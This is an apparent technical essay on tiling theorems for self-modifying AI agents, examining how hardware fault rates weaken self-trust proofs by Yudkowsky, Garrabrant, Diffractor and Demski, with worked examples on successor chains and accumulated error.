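For the successor proof to work, A1 has to draw a conclusion about the actions A0 actually takes. A proof that an action is safe stays valid when A1 learns that Σ suggested the action, but the action's expected value can change. A1 needs to know what the bet is worth given that A0 takes it, but Δ has calculated only what it is worth given Δ's own information.

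Δ could correct for this if it knew how Σ chooses. Suppose Σ suggests the bet with probability h after heads and with probability t after tails. Once Σ has made the suggestion, the probability of heads is h/(h + t), so the bet is worth:

10 + 40h/(h + t)

This reaches A0's threshold of $20 as long as t is no more than three times h. The formula extends the paper's example. But Δ now needs reliable values for h and t, even though the two components were separated so that nobody would have to know how Σ works.

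Hardware faults can do similar damage if they cluster in the decisions with the most at stake. A processor may run hottest, and therefore make the most errors, during the long calculations that important decisions require. As an invented example, suppose A0 makes 1,000 decisions, 990 with $10 at stake and ten with $100,000 at stake. A0 suffers exactly one fault and loses the whole stake of the affected decision.

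If the fault is equally likely to affect any decision, the expected loss is about $1,010. If it always affects one of the ten large decisions, the loss is $100,000. The fault rate is one in a thousand in both cases, so they look the same in an error log that records only the number of faults. A1 needs a separate q for the decisions that matter most, but these are rare, so A1 will have few observations to estimate that q from.

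### Reading the successor's probability

For agents that reason with probabilities, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff propose a rule of trust in equation 7.22. If A1 learns that A0 gives φ the probability p, A1 should adopt p as its own probability for φ. With P₁ for A1's probabilities and P₀ for A0's, one can write this as:

P₁(φ | P₀(φ) = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". This would replace the soundness step, "A0 has proved φ, so φ is true", with "A0 thinks φ is 99% likely, so φ is 99% likely".

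In this exact form the rule fails even on perfect hardware. Let W₀ be the sentence "A0 gives this sentence a probability of less than 30%". If A1 learns that A0's probability for W₀ is 0.2, it knows that W₀ is true and should give it a probability of 1. If A1 learns that the number is 0.4, it knows that W₀ is false. There is no value of p at which A1 should agree with A0. (This example and the calculations below are not from the paper.)

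Most statements are not like W₀, so suppose φ is an ordinary claim about the world and the rule would be correct for it on perfect hardware. A1 reads A0's probability from a register and finds p. With probability q, the register is corrupted and the reading has nothing to do with φ. In that case φ is true with some probability r. The probability that A1 should give φ is then:

(1 − q)p + qr

Let p be 0.999999, q be 0.001 and r be 0.5. The correct value is then 0.999 × 0.999999 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.9995, so A1 would be wrong to adopt p exactly. But A1 can still trust p to within q, because p differs from the correct value by q(p − r), and p and r both lie between 0 and 1.

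For some decisions, that tolerance is too large. The reading implies a one-in-a-million chance that φ is false, while the correct chance is about one in 2,000. If acting on φ when it is false costs $1,000,000, the expected loss is about $501 instead of $1. A0 can't remove this risk by finding better evidence for φ, because A1 should give φ a probability of only 0.9995 even if A0 has a proof and reports a probability of 1. A parent that required 0.9999 could never act on such a report without a better register or an independent second reading.

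The q in the formula must also be the probability of corruption given the number A1 has read, which can be much higher than the register's overall fault rate. Suppose the register fails one time in a thousand and always reads 0.999999 when it does, while a working A0 reports this number for only one statement in ten thousand. Out of ten million readings, about 10,000 are 0.999999 because the register failed, and only about 1,000 are genuine reports of that number.

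When A1 reads 0.999999, the probability that the register has failed is therefore about 91%. With r still at 0.5, the formula gives φ a probability of about 0.55. The reading is within q of this correct value, but a tolerance of 0.91 rules out almost no values. A reading of 0.3 would be more reliable, because in this example only a working register can produce it.

### Self-trust in logical induction

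Christiano and colleagues had shown only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them day by day.

"Logical Induction" treats an algorithm's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Let Pₙ(φ) be the algorithm's probability for φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.5, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

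The 30% sentence again causes no contradiction. For each day n, let Wₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents". If these prices were well below 30 cents day after day, a trader could keep buying shares that turn out to be worth $1. If they were well above 30 cents, the trader could keep selling shares that turn out to be worthless. A logical inductor's prices for Wₙ therefore approach 30 cents as n grows.

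Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem. Let f(n) be some day later than n. Roughly, when n is large, the following is at least p, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows:

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p)

This means that, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, the inductor's current probability for φ is at least about p. This is again because traders could otherwise profit. Suppose a trader could buy φ on day n for less than p, in a deal that is cancelled unless the price on day f(n) is above p. Whenever the deal went ahead, the trader could then sell the share for more than it had cost.

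The exact theorem has to replace the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one because of sentences like "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be at most p". If the later price of that sentence is above p, the sentence is false, so its probability under the sharp condition is zero instead of p. Under the gradual condition, a later price gets no weight if it is p or less, full weight if it is at least p + δ, and partial weight in between. The sentence then causes no problem, because its later price ends up so close to p that it gets almost no weight.

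The theorem assumes that the same algorithm produces the later probabilities. P_f(n)(φ) is the number this algorithm yields for day f(n), and mathematics fixes that number just as it fixes a digit of π. If a particle flips a bit on day f(n), the theorem remains true, but the register no longer contains P_f(n)(φ). The theorem also doesn't apply to a successor that A1 has given a different algorithm. Self-trust could therefore help with the soundness step of the successor proof, but A1 would still need the inspection premise that A0's machine acts on what the algorithm yields.

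These are also statements about the long run. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so an algorithm can still be a logical inductor if faults in its output make its prices wrong on a finite number of days. This tolerance may not protect the agent's decisions, since those days could include every day on which it makes one. And if a machine runs forever with the same chance of a fault each day, independently of other days, faults will almost certainly occur on infinitely many days.

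An agent could try to learn about its faults the way it learns about everything else. If it regularly found out which of its earlier register readings had been correct, it could assign probabilities to future readings being correct, then apply the formula for corrupted reports to those readings. This would be an addition to logical induction, since the self-trust theorem alone does not give a value for q.

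### An attempt at a tiling proof

A researcher who writes as Diffractor tried to use this kind of self-trust in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will make its next choice. The proof aims to show that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing programs that do the same. It makes four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the particular action that the agent will take.
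- The environment is fair, which means that an action is worth the same whichever program chose it.
- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next. If a rival knows the steps of a dance that earns a reward, the agent can compute the next step and perform it without handing over control.
- The agent trusts its later probabilities, even when it supposes that a given statement about its next choice is true.

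With these assumptions, the agent never needs to become a different kind of agent, because it can copy whatever a better program would do.

The post does not discuss hardware faults, but they would violate its first assumption. In the register bet, the action the program chooses is worth $20, but if a fault spoils it with probability 0.001, "I take an action" is worth $18.98, which is close but not equal. Diffractor considers the proof's dependence on exact equalities a weakness even without faults, because logical inductors satisfy the relevant properties only in the limit. The post leaves open how such noise would affect long chains of trust, though Diffractor finds it promising that the proof requires looking only one step ahead.

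A commenter objected to the assumption about later probabilities, pointing out that a logical inductor never gives some true statements a probability of 1, even in the limit. Diffractor replied that the proof needs the assumption only for statements that the agent will have settled by the next step, such as which action it took, but later became less confident about this. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace an exact assumption in a related theorem with a gap that vanishes on average. A constant fault rate might prevent the gap from vanishing.

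Diffractor's proof also conflicts with exploration, which means occasionally taking a random action to learn what it does. The proof requires the later agent to always choose the action with the highest expected utility, and an agent that explores sometimes chooses another. A fault that changes the agent's action violates the same requirement.

Without exploration, however, an agent may keep false beliefs about actions it never takes. The post mentions the "cosmic ray problem" as an example, in which an agent thinks it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its processor. It therefore expects the action to come with other malfunctions and end badly. So it never takes the action or discovers that a working machine could take it safely.

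This effect can be strong. Suppose an action is worth $20 on a working machine and loses $1,000 on a damaged one. The agent assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that its program will choose the action and a one-in-a-million chance that damage will cause it. Given that the action occurs, damage is a thousand times as likely as choice to be the cause, so the agent calculates an expected value of about −$999. An agent that assumed H would calculate $20 and take the action.

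In this case, modeling faults makes the agent's decision worse. The agent could avoid the mistake by calculating the action's value if its program chose it, then subtracting for the faults that might follow. But that requires distinguishing what its program chooses from what its machine does, and a single probability for "I take this action" combines the two.

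## What faults do to tiling theorems for expected-utility agents

In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, following up Armstrong's observation about Löb's theorem. They describe their proofs as sketches. Their model describes an agent entirely by what it does after each observation, so it too uses the same term for what the program chooses and what the machine does.

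### Policies that change themselves

A policy π assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a fixed way to certain other observations. Every self-modifying action a has a counterpart, â, that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. If a is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, â is the robot pretending to do so.

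Suppose a robot guards a warehouse. In the morning it can wait, solder in a switch that will lock the door that evening, or pretend to solder. In the evening it can lock the door, which is worth $100, or leave it open, which is worth $40. The morning action matters only if it changes what happens in the evening.

To compare policies that modify themselves with policies that don't, Demski and colleagues define an operation, elim, that replaces one self-modifying action with its harmless twin and writes the responses the action would have forced into the policy. Applied to "solder in the morning, leave the door open in the evening", it gives "pretend to solder in the morning, lock the door in the evening". Repeating elim until no self-modifying action is left gives the effective policy, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π. This requires assuming that the process ends and that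 the order of the steps doesn't matter, which rules out, for example, two modifications that keep undoing each other.

### Updateless decision theory

The agents in the theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. The standard illustration is a game in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. The predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. A UDT agent pays anyway, because a policy of paying is worth $45 on average before the toss.

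Dai's two versions of the theory differ in how much the agent chooses at once. Let V(π) be the agent's expected utility, under its prior probabilities, if its policy is π. UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy with the highest V(π). UDT 1.0 picks an action for one observation at a time, choosing the action with the highest expected utility given that its policy responds to that observation with that action.

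Choosing one action at a time can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 picks green twice. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that thinks its other choice is red with probability s expects 5s dollars from red and 10(1 − s) from green, so it picks red if s is above two thirds. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

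An updateless agent can still use a thermometer on its own processor, because its policy can include a different response for each reading. Demski and colleagues show this with a variant of the coin game in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor bases its payment on what the agent would do after those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In this case UDT gives the same answer as ordinary updating.

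### The first theorem

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1 and assumes only Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same value: if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then V(π₁) = V(π₂).

The theorem concludes that UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The full proof is short:

1. Let πₘ be any policy that includes a self-modifying action.
2. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), includes none, so elim has nothing left to remove from it. Therefore eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ).
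3. So πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness V(πₘ) = V(eff(πₘ)).
4. Every self-modifying policy thus has a non-self-modifying rival that is exactly as good, and cannot be strictly better than all of them.

The theorem does not forbid self-modification, because the two policies are tied and an agent may break a tie either way. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the result because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation. The agent therefore never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict, which is the situation Vingean reflection is about.

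### Where the hardware comes in

Policy Fairness is meant to exclude environments that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for running on a RISC processor (a common type of general-purpose chip) instead of a graphics processor, or for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish an agent for tiling.

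Two processors running the same program can differ in how often they miscalculate, and the agent on the less reliable one then does worse even in an ordinary environment. Policy Fairness has no exception for this difference, which can arise without anything as strange as an environment that inspects the agent's processor and penalizes it for having the wrong kind.

The operation elim also assumes reliable hardware. It replaces each modification with the responses that the modification was supposed to install, because self-modifications in this model are "absolutely sure to work" (footnote 5). The model doesn't cover modifications that fail, for example because a robot's soldering iron slips.

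### A bound on the damage

Suppose that a modification fails with probability q. (The derivation below does not come from the paper.) Let R be the difference in utility between the best and the worst possible outcome. Compare πₘ with eff(πₘ):

1. When the modification works, both policies lead to the same behaviour, and fairness gives them the same utility.
2. When it fails, which happens with probability q, their utilities can differ by at most R.
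3. So V(πₘ) and V(eff(πₘ)) differ by at most qR.

Since eff(πₘ) does not modify itself, Theorem 1 weakens to the claim that no self-modifying policy is better than the best non-self-modifying policy by more than qR. Setting q = 0 gives the original theorem.

Suppose q is one in a million. If utility is in dollars and no two outcomes differ by more than $1, the agent may prefer a self-modification by at most a ten-thousandth of a cent. If outcomes range over a billion dollars, it may prefer one by up to $1,000. In both cases the bound is a millionth of the range, and changing the units of utility would not affect any decision. The bound's usefulness depends on how it compares with the amounts usually at stake in the agent's decisions. A $1,000 bound gives almost no protection to an agent that usually chooses between options worth $20 and $50 but could in principle cause a billion-dollar disaster.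 If utility has no upper or lower limit, there is no bound.

Engineers may be able to lower the bound by finding out the most a failure can cost. If a botched modification never costs more than $50,000, they can use that figure in place of R, and the bound drops from $1,000 to five cents.

*Abram Demski*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS, describes Demski's view that safety proofs always need assumptions and that researchers have to keep track of them. The term qR keeps track of one assumption about hardware by replacing a premise that is strictly false of every real machine with a number that engineers can estimate.

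The bound covers the worst case, and many failures weaken the theorem less. If a failed modification leaves the old policy in place, and the chance of failure doesn't depend on anything else that affects utility, then the value of πₘ is a weighted average of the values of two non-self-modifying policies. It can't exceed the larger of the two, so Theorem 1 still holds exactly. Any risk of a worse outcome breaks the tie in favour of leaving the code alone.

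Faults make an agent prefer self-modification when they affect the agent that does *not* modify itself. Suppose the warehouse robot's processor has a 1% chance of leaving the door open in the evening after its program has chosen to lock it, while the soldered switch always works. Pretending to solder and then choosing to lock is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = $99.40, and soldering is worth $100. The two policies have the same effective policy, but their values differ by $0.60, which equals qR with q = 1% and an outcome range R of $60.

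### Choosing one action at a time

Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0. It keeps Policy Fairness and adds Policy Coordination, which applies when some other policy is at least as good overall as π*, the policy the agent actually follows. After every observation, the agent must then judge the other policy's action to be at least as good as its own. This excludes the two-button trap, where pressing green twice is the better policy but each press looks worse by itself.

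The proof assumes, for contradiction, that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every action that is not self-modifying. Fairness implies that eff(π*) is as good as π* overall. Coordination then implies that the agent judges the action eff(π*) takes after this observation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference, because eff(π*) never takes a self-modifying action.

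Theorem 2 is much less tolerant of faults than Theorem 1. Policy Coordination applies only to policies that are at least as good as π*. If a more reliable switch makes the robot's self-modifying policy better than its effective policy by even a trillionth of a dollar, the condition isn't met and the proof fails. Adding a small error term to the conclusion wouldn't repair it, because the assumption doesn't limit how much worse the individual action may look. One could also require that a policy which is nearly as good overall takes actions that look nearly as good, but that is a stronger assumption, and Demski and colleagues already consider the existing one hard to justify because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

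Theorem 3 replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. There are five in all:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one observation, which is not the current one. The response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin, given that the policy already contains the forced response.
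- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* For two observations, some pair of responses is best. The agent may not know which pair this is. But if it supposes that its second response will be the one from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as that pair would.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the response which looks best after the second observation, considered alone, is also the response from the best pair in which the first response is not a self-modification.
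- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it responds to each observation as UDT 1.0 prescribes, even if it does not know which response that is.

An "argmax" is the option with the highest value. The proof compares soldering with the robot's other choices in six steps:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot will lock the door in the evening. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
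2. Pretending is one of the actions that don't modify the robot, so step 1's value is at most that of the best such morning action, given that the robot will lock the door.
3. That is at most the value of the best pair consisting of a non-self-modifying morning action and an evening action.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, this is at most the value of the best morning action given that the robot will do its part of the best pair in the evening, whatever that turns out to be.
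5. By Action Coordination, the robot can replace "its part of the best pair" with "whatever looks best in the evening".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot already knows that it will do whatever looks best in the evening, so it can drop the condition. What remains is simply the value of its best morning action that isn't a self-modification.

So soldering is no better than the best alternative. Here the agent trusts its later choice because it knows how it will choose, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. This requires assuming Faith in Joint Argmax, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider this assumption almost a violation of the principle that trust must not depend on prediction.

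### The program's choice or the machine's movement

With the faulty evening processor, soldering is better than waiting by $0.60, so some step in this proof must fail. Which one depends on what "the robot locks the door" means. (This analysis is not in the paper.)

If it means that the robot's program chooses to lock the door, step 1 fails, because pretending to solder and then choosing to lock is worth $99.40 on this processor, not $100. The robot may still be certain that its program follows UDT 1.0.

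If it means that the door actually gets locked, step 1 holds, because the robot gets $100 whether the switch or the processor locks the door. But step 6 fails, because the robot is only 99% sure that its machine will do what UDT 1.0 prescribes. Waiting is worth $100 given that the machine does so, but $99.40 overall.

The final comparison includes the same $0.60 under both readings. Changing the definition moves the error from the environment to the agent's knowledge of itself, much as redefining "action" earlier moved the stuck valve from the inspection premise to the default. Using the first reading in step 1 and the second in step 6 can hide the error, which is a good reason to settle the meaning of π* before discussing hardware.

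If Fine-Grained Fairness holds only to within qR, Theorem 3 still implies that no self-modifying action is better than the best alternative by more than qR. The proof uses the assumption once, at the start, and the later steps leave the error unchanged.

### When the agent should modify itself

The robot's preference is not a defect. Suppose someone offers it a new processor that fails one evening in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The improvement is worth $60 × 0.0099, or about $0.59 an evening, so the robot should pay up to about $217 to use the new processor for a year.

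The model in the 2025 paper can't represent this purchase. Moving the same program to another chip changes no entry in the policy, so by Policy Fairness the robot should be indifferent between replacing its processor and pretending to replace it. Limited Self-Modification doesn't fit either, because it requires a modification to affect exactly one later response. A new processor changes none of the responses in the policy, but it affects how reliably the robot carries out all of them.

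Redundancy is worthwhile for the same reason. If the robot runs its evening decision on three of the old processors and acts on the majority, it goes wrong only if at least two fail. If faults are independent and the voting circuit always works, the chance of this is about 0.03%, so the robot gets nearly all the benefit of the new chip. If a theorem concluded that a good agent never makes such changes, the agent it described would be badly designed.

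*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* treats an incentive to self-modify in an unfair environment as not really fixable. This seems right for an environment that punishes agents for maximising expected utility. But when the incentive comes from a faulty processor, nobody should want to remove it, because an agent that follows it repairs the machine.

Designers want to preserve the agent's goal and its way of deciding. A new processor and a voting circuit leave both intact, but the soldered switch takes the evening decision away from the robot. In the example so far, the robot loses nothing by this because locking is always right, and it would even prefer the switch to the new processor by about half a cent. Now suppose that on one evening in 50 a driver is due back late. The door should then stay open, so the values of the two evening actions are reversed. The robot can look this up,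 but the switch locks the door regardless. The switch is now worth 100 − 0.02 × 60 = $98.80 an evening, less than the $99.40 that the robot gets by deciding for itself on its old processor.

With the same $60 at stake each time, an agent does better to hard-wire a response than to decide each time if and only if the hard-wired response is wrong less often than the hardware is. Poor hardware therefore gives an agent a reason to replace its judgement with fixed rules, and better hardware removes that reason without any change to the agent's design.

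Faults can also affect whether an agent keeps its goal. Agents have an incentive to leave their utility function alone, since their future versions will then work towards the same ends. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied this formally. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), the earlier paper proved that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. The 2020 paper shows that the option can harm agents with bounded rationality. An agent on a faulty machine falls somewhere between these two cases, because its program may be perfectly rational while its behaviour is not.

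Suppose the better processor comes with a program that has a slightly different goal, and that the program's choices would cost the robot $0.20 an evening by its present goal. The robot loses $0.60 an evening to faults now and would lose less than a cent on the new chip, so it should accept the package if it can't get the chip without the program. It would turn down a change of goal that cost it a dollar an evening. More generally, an agent would give up at most qR, measured by its present goal, to escape its hardware. With a range of a billion dollars and a fault probability of one in a million, that is $1,000. Designers can reduce this incentive by offering the chip without the program, or by giving the agent a reliable machine from the start.

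### Errors that learning removes

A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes other assumptions of Theorem 3. It has no named author or date, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later than that. It also shows no sign of peer review, and its results deserve some caution until other researchers have checked them.

The first result concerns Faith in Joint Argmax. The note shows that if the agent's expectation falls short of the value of the best pair by at most ε, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and its other steps are exact, so the error does not grow. If the robot underestimates the value of its evening choice by up to $2, it may wrongly prefer soldering by up to $2, but no more. For a theorem about all of the agent's decisions, ε must be the largest shortfall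 over all relevant pairs of observations.

Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also get tolerances, and the three errors add up. To bound the errors from these two, the note proves a lemma about an agent that conditions on C′ instead of C. If C and C′ coincide whenever some good event happens, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the switch changes expected utility by at most the probability that the good event fails given C plus the probability that it fails given C′. For utilities with range R, the bound is R times as large.

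The lemma was written for mistakes in reasoning, but it also applies to the robot, although this application is not in the note. Let the good event be that the machine does what the program chooses in the evening. Let C be "the robot waits, and the machine does what UDT 1.0 prescribes", and let C′ be "the robot waits". The good event never fails given C, and fails 1% of the time given C′. The bound is therefore 0.01 × $60 = $0.60, the same as before.

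The note then argues that the agent's mistakes diminish as it learns. It models the agent as a boundedly rational inductive agent, a kind of learner that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer introduced in 2023. Such an agent faces a decision repeatedly and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a payoff. A hypothesis gains influence when its recommendations yield the promised payoffs, so the agent can't keep earning less than a reliable hypothesis promises. Under the note's conditions, the agent's average loss from bad estimates tends to zero. If the best pair of actions is better than all others by at least a fixed margin, the share of rounds in which the agent picks it tends to 100%.

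An agent can keep making mistakes forever even if its average error tends to zero. For example, an agent that errs on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has erred only seven times by day one million, so its average error is tiny. But one of its later mistakes may fall on a day when it can make an irreversible change to itself.

### Why learning does not repair a chip

More data reduces the error in the robot's estimate of its fault rate, but not the fault rate itself. Suppose the robot starts with no idea how often its processor fails and keeps a record. Its estimate of the 1% fault rate is typically off by about one percentage point after 100 evenings, about a tenth of a point after 10,000, and about a hundredth after a million. Its uncertainty about the rate tends to zero, but it still loses an average of $0.60 an evening to faults. Knowing the rate may lead the robot to install a fan or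 buy a new chip, either of which can lower the rate.

The note's final theorems don't cover this loss, because they assume fairness holds exactly for the true values. Under that assumption, soldering has the same true value as its harmless twin combined with the forced response. Only the agent's estimates of the two may differ, and learning brings those estimates together. If the true values instead differ by $0.60, accurate estimates will also differ by $0.60, and a robot that learns well will become more certain that it should solder.

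Whether the agent ever finds out depends on how it explores. In one version of the theorem, it must try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification, because it can pretend to do so and use the fairness assumption to infer what the real modification would be worth. The note presents this as an advantage, but on faulty hardware the inference misleads the agent. The robot pretends to solder, chooses to lock the door in the evening, and earns $99.40 on average. It concludes that soldering would also be worth $99.40, and more pretending will not correct the error. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* similarly uses its own fairness assumption to avoid some experiments.

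The robot could settle the matter for a switch by trying the real modification, because it can unsolder the switch the next day. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent modification is, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. The same version of the theorem also assumes that each combination of actions keeps the same average payoff over time. A processor with a steady fault rate satisfies this assumption, but if the processor wears out, the assumption fails and the robot's old records will make the processor look more reliable than it is.

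The note's results also don't fully cover a parent and its successor, because they are about an agent that changes one of its own responses and keeps using the same probabilities. If the successor has its own learning process, there are two sets of probabilities, and the note acknowledges that one of its central lemmas would have to be rewritten.

Demski has since changed how his model treats the effects of actions. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, from January 2026, he describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. In the second paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, which is closer to how hardware behaves. Opening a steam valve next to the processor can now alter the agent's later choices, whereas the first model treated it as an ordinary action that couldn't. In *Coherent Care*, another 2026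 post, Demski writes that he has many ideas for the next tiling theorem and has found it difficult to narrow them down to an achievable step.

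## Whether a small fault rate stays small over many successors

Most of the arguments so far concern one parent and one successor. Over that single step, a fault probability of one in a million barely changes the conclusions, so it matters little whether someone assumes H, models the faults or relies on probabilistic trust. The choice matters more over a long line of successors. If H covers every machine in the line, it becomes less likely to be true as the line grows. An agent with a fault model has to add up the risks from machines that nobody has designed yet. A tiling proof that allows an error of ε at each step may allow a large error in total.

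### A billion self-modifications

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Vingean Reflection*, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, disagreed about long lines of successors in an online discussion of MIRI's research. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain. It tries to become superintelligent while preserving its values by making billions of mostly small changes to itself, judging the safety of each with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the emulation to break, end up with very different values, or realise how much confidence each change requires and make far fewer than a billion. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes.

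Steinhardt thought that some kind of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to formal logic could probably be safe enough. He also pointed out that the agent chooses its own changes, so it can make only changes that existing methods of program analysis can verify. Fallenstein answered that those methods analyse the behaviour of a particular program. They don't help the first agent judge the millionth, which a much smarter agent will have designed on principles the first doesn't understand. The first agent needs a general argument that each later agent, up to the millionth, is safe because the one before it builds only safe agents.

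The exchange was about errors of reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies to hardware. Suppose each change has an independent probability q of causing a harmful fault. The chance that none of a billion changes causes one is (1 − q)^1,000,000,000. For this chance to be 99%, q must be about one in 100 billion. If q is one in a billion, the chance is only 37%, and if q is one in a million, it is practically zero.

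Formal proofs do not remove the need for a very low fault rate, because a machine has to check each proof and install each change. If the machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault at each change, the chance of at least one fault over a billion changes is about 63%, even if every proof is correct. Another participant in the discussion, for a different purpose, imagined a robot whose program, compilers and hardware the goddess Athena had checked for glitches. Without such a check, each step in Fallenstein's general argument needs its own premise that a machine works correctly.

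A q of one in 100 billion is low enough whether or not faults are independent, because the chance of at least one fault is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If faults cluster, a higher q may also be low enough. In the extreme case where one bad chip causes every fault in the line, the chance of a fault-free line is the chance that the chip is good, however long the line is.

### Nine delegations

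The register bet, with its $20 gain, $1,000 loss and required expected value above $10, shows how quickly a realistic requirement can run out. Suppose that the agent delegates the job to a successor, which delegates it again, and so on, n times in all. Each delegation has an independent probability q of a fault that leads to a wrong setting. (This extension of the bet and the calculations based on it do not come from the literature.) The job is worth:

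20(1 − q)ⁿ − 1000(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) = 1020(1 − q)ⁿ − 1000

With q = 0.001, nine delegations leave an expected value of $10.86 and ten leave $9.85. The agent can therefore approve nine delegations but not a tenth. This limit comes from the hardware, so it would be the same even if every agent in the line could prove its successor's reasoning sound.

The limit creates a difficulty for tiling. Suppose nine delegations have gone well and the ninth successor considers a tenth. For that successor, one more delegation is worth $18.98, so the $10 criterion permits it. The tenth successor would approve another for the same reason. Each is right about its own decision, because the earlier risks have passed. But the first agent has to judge the whole line of successors in advance, and if every successor applies the criterion afresh, the line has no limit.

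The first agent could pass on a count of the delegations remaining, allowing itself nine, its successor eight, and the next agent seven. This looks like the descending chain of theories that the Löbian obstacle produced, although better hardware allows a longer one. If q is one in a million, the count starts at 9,852. The agents still do not have quite the same criterion, since each has a smaller allowance than its parent.

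An agent that maximises expected value, without insisting on a minimum, would accept much more risk. Suppose each successor is better at the job than its parent, so that each delegation adds $2 to the reward if no fault occurs. With q = 0.001, the agent does best with 489 delegations, and a 490th would add nothing. By then the reward is $998, the expected value is about $225, and the chance that a fault ruins everything is about 39%. Someone who built such an agent because each step was 99.9% reliable might not expect the total risk to be so high.

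### Fault rates that keep falling

The line of successors can continue forever if each machine is sufficiently more reliable than the last. Suppose the first delegation has a fault probability of 0.004, and the probability halves with each later delegation. The sum of these probabilities stays below 0.008 however long the line gets. Faults therefore cost less than 0.008 × $1,020 = $8.16 on average, which is the qR bound with q summed over the whole line. The job is always worth more than $11.84, so the agent can approve a line of any length.

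Even if fault probabilities fall towards zero from one successor to the next, the total risk may not stay small. If the probabilities are 0.004 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the agent can approve only six delegations. If faults are independent, an endless line of successors has some chance of never suffering one if and only if the probabilities have a finite sum and none of them is 1. Otherwise a fault is certain to occur eventually.

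The halving schedule is demanding, since the fault probability has to fall to about four in a trillion by the thirty-first delegation. Designers could use a slower schedule and still keep the sum finite, but they would need a reason to believe that reliability will keep improving through generations of machines that do not exist yet. A more capable successor may well design better chips, but it may also choose faster or cheaper ones that fail more often, particularly if its goal rewards speed.

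### Errors that successors inherit

In the register example, one fault anywhere in the line is final. Real faults vary in how long they last, and this affects whether they accumulate. Suppose each generation has a probability q of acquiring an error and, if it has one, a probability r of removing it. (The model is a standard one, but this use of it does not come from the tiling literature.)

- A transient error affects one generation and then disappears, so r is 1. With q = 0.001, about one generation in a thousand is in error, whether the line has ten generations or ten million.
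- A repairable error lasts until something corrects it. The share of generations in error settles at q/(q + r). With q = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this is just under 1%.
- For an error that every later successor copies, r is 0. The chance that the error has entered the line after n generations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which passes 50% after 693 generations and keeps rising towards certainty.

The damage from a transient error may still be permanent. If a machine opens the steam valve once by mistake, it may wreck the building, and the building will still be wrecked even if the next generation's circuits are perfect.

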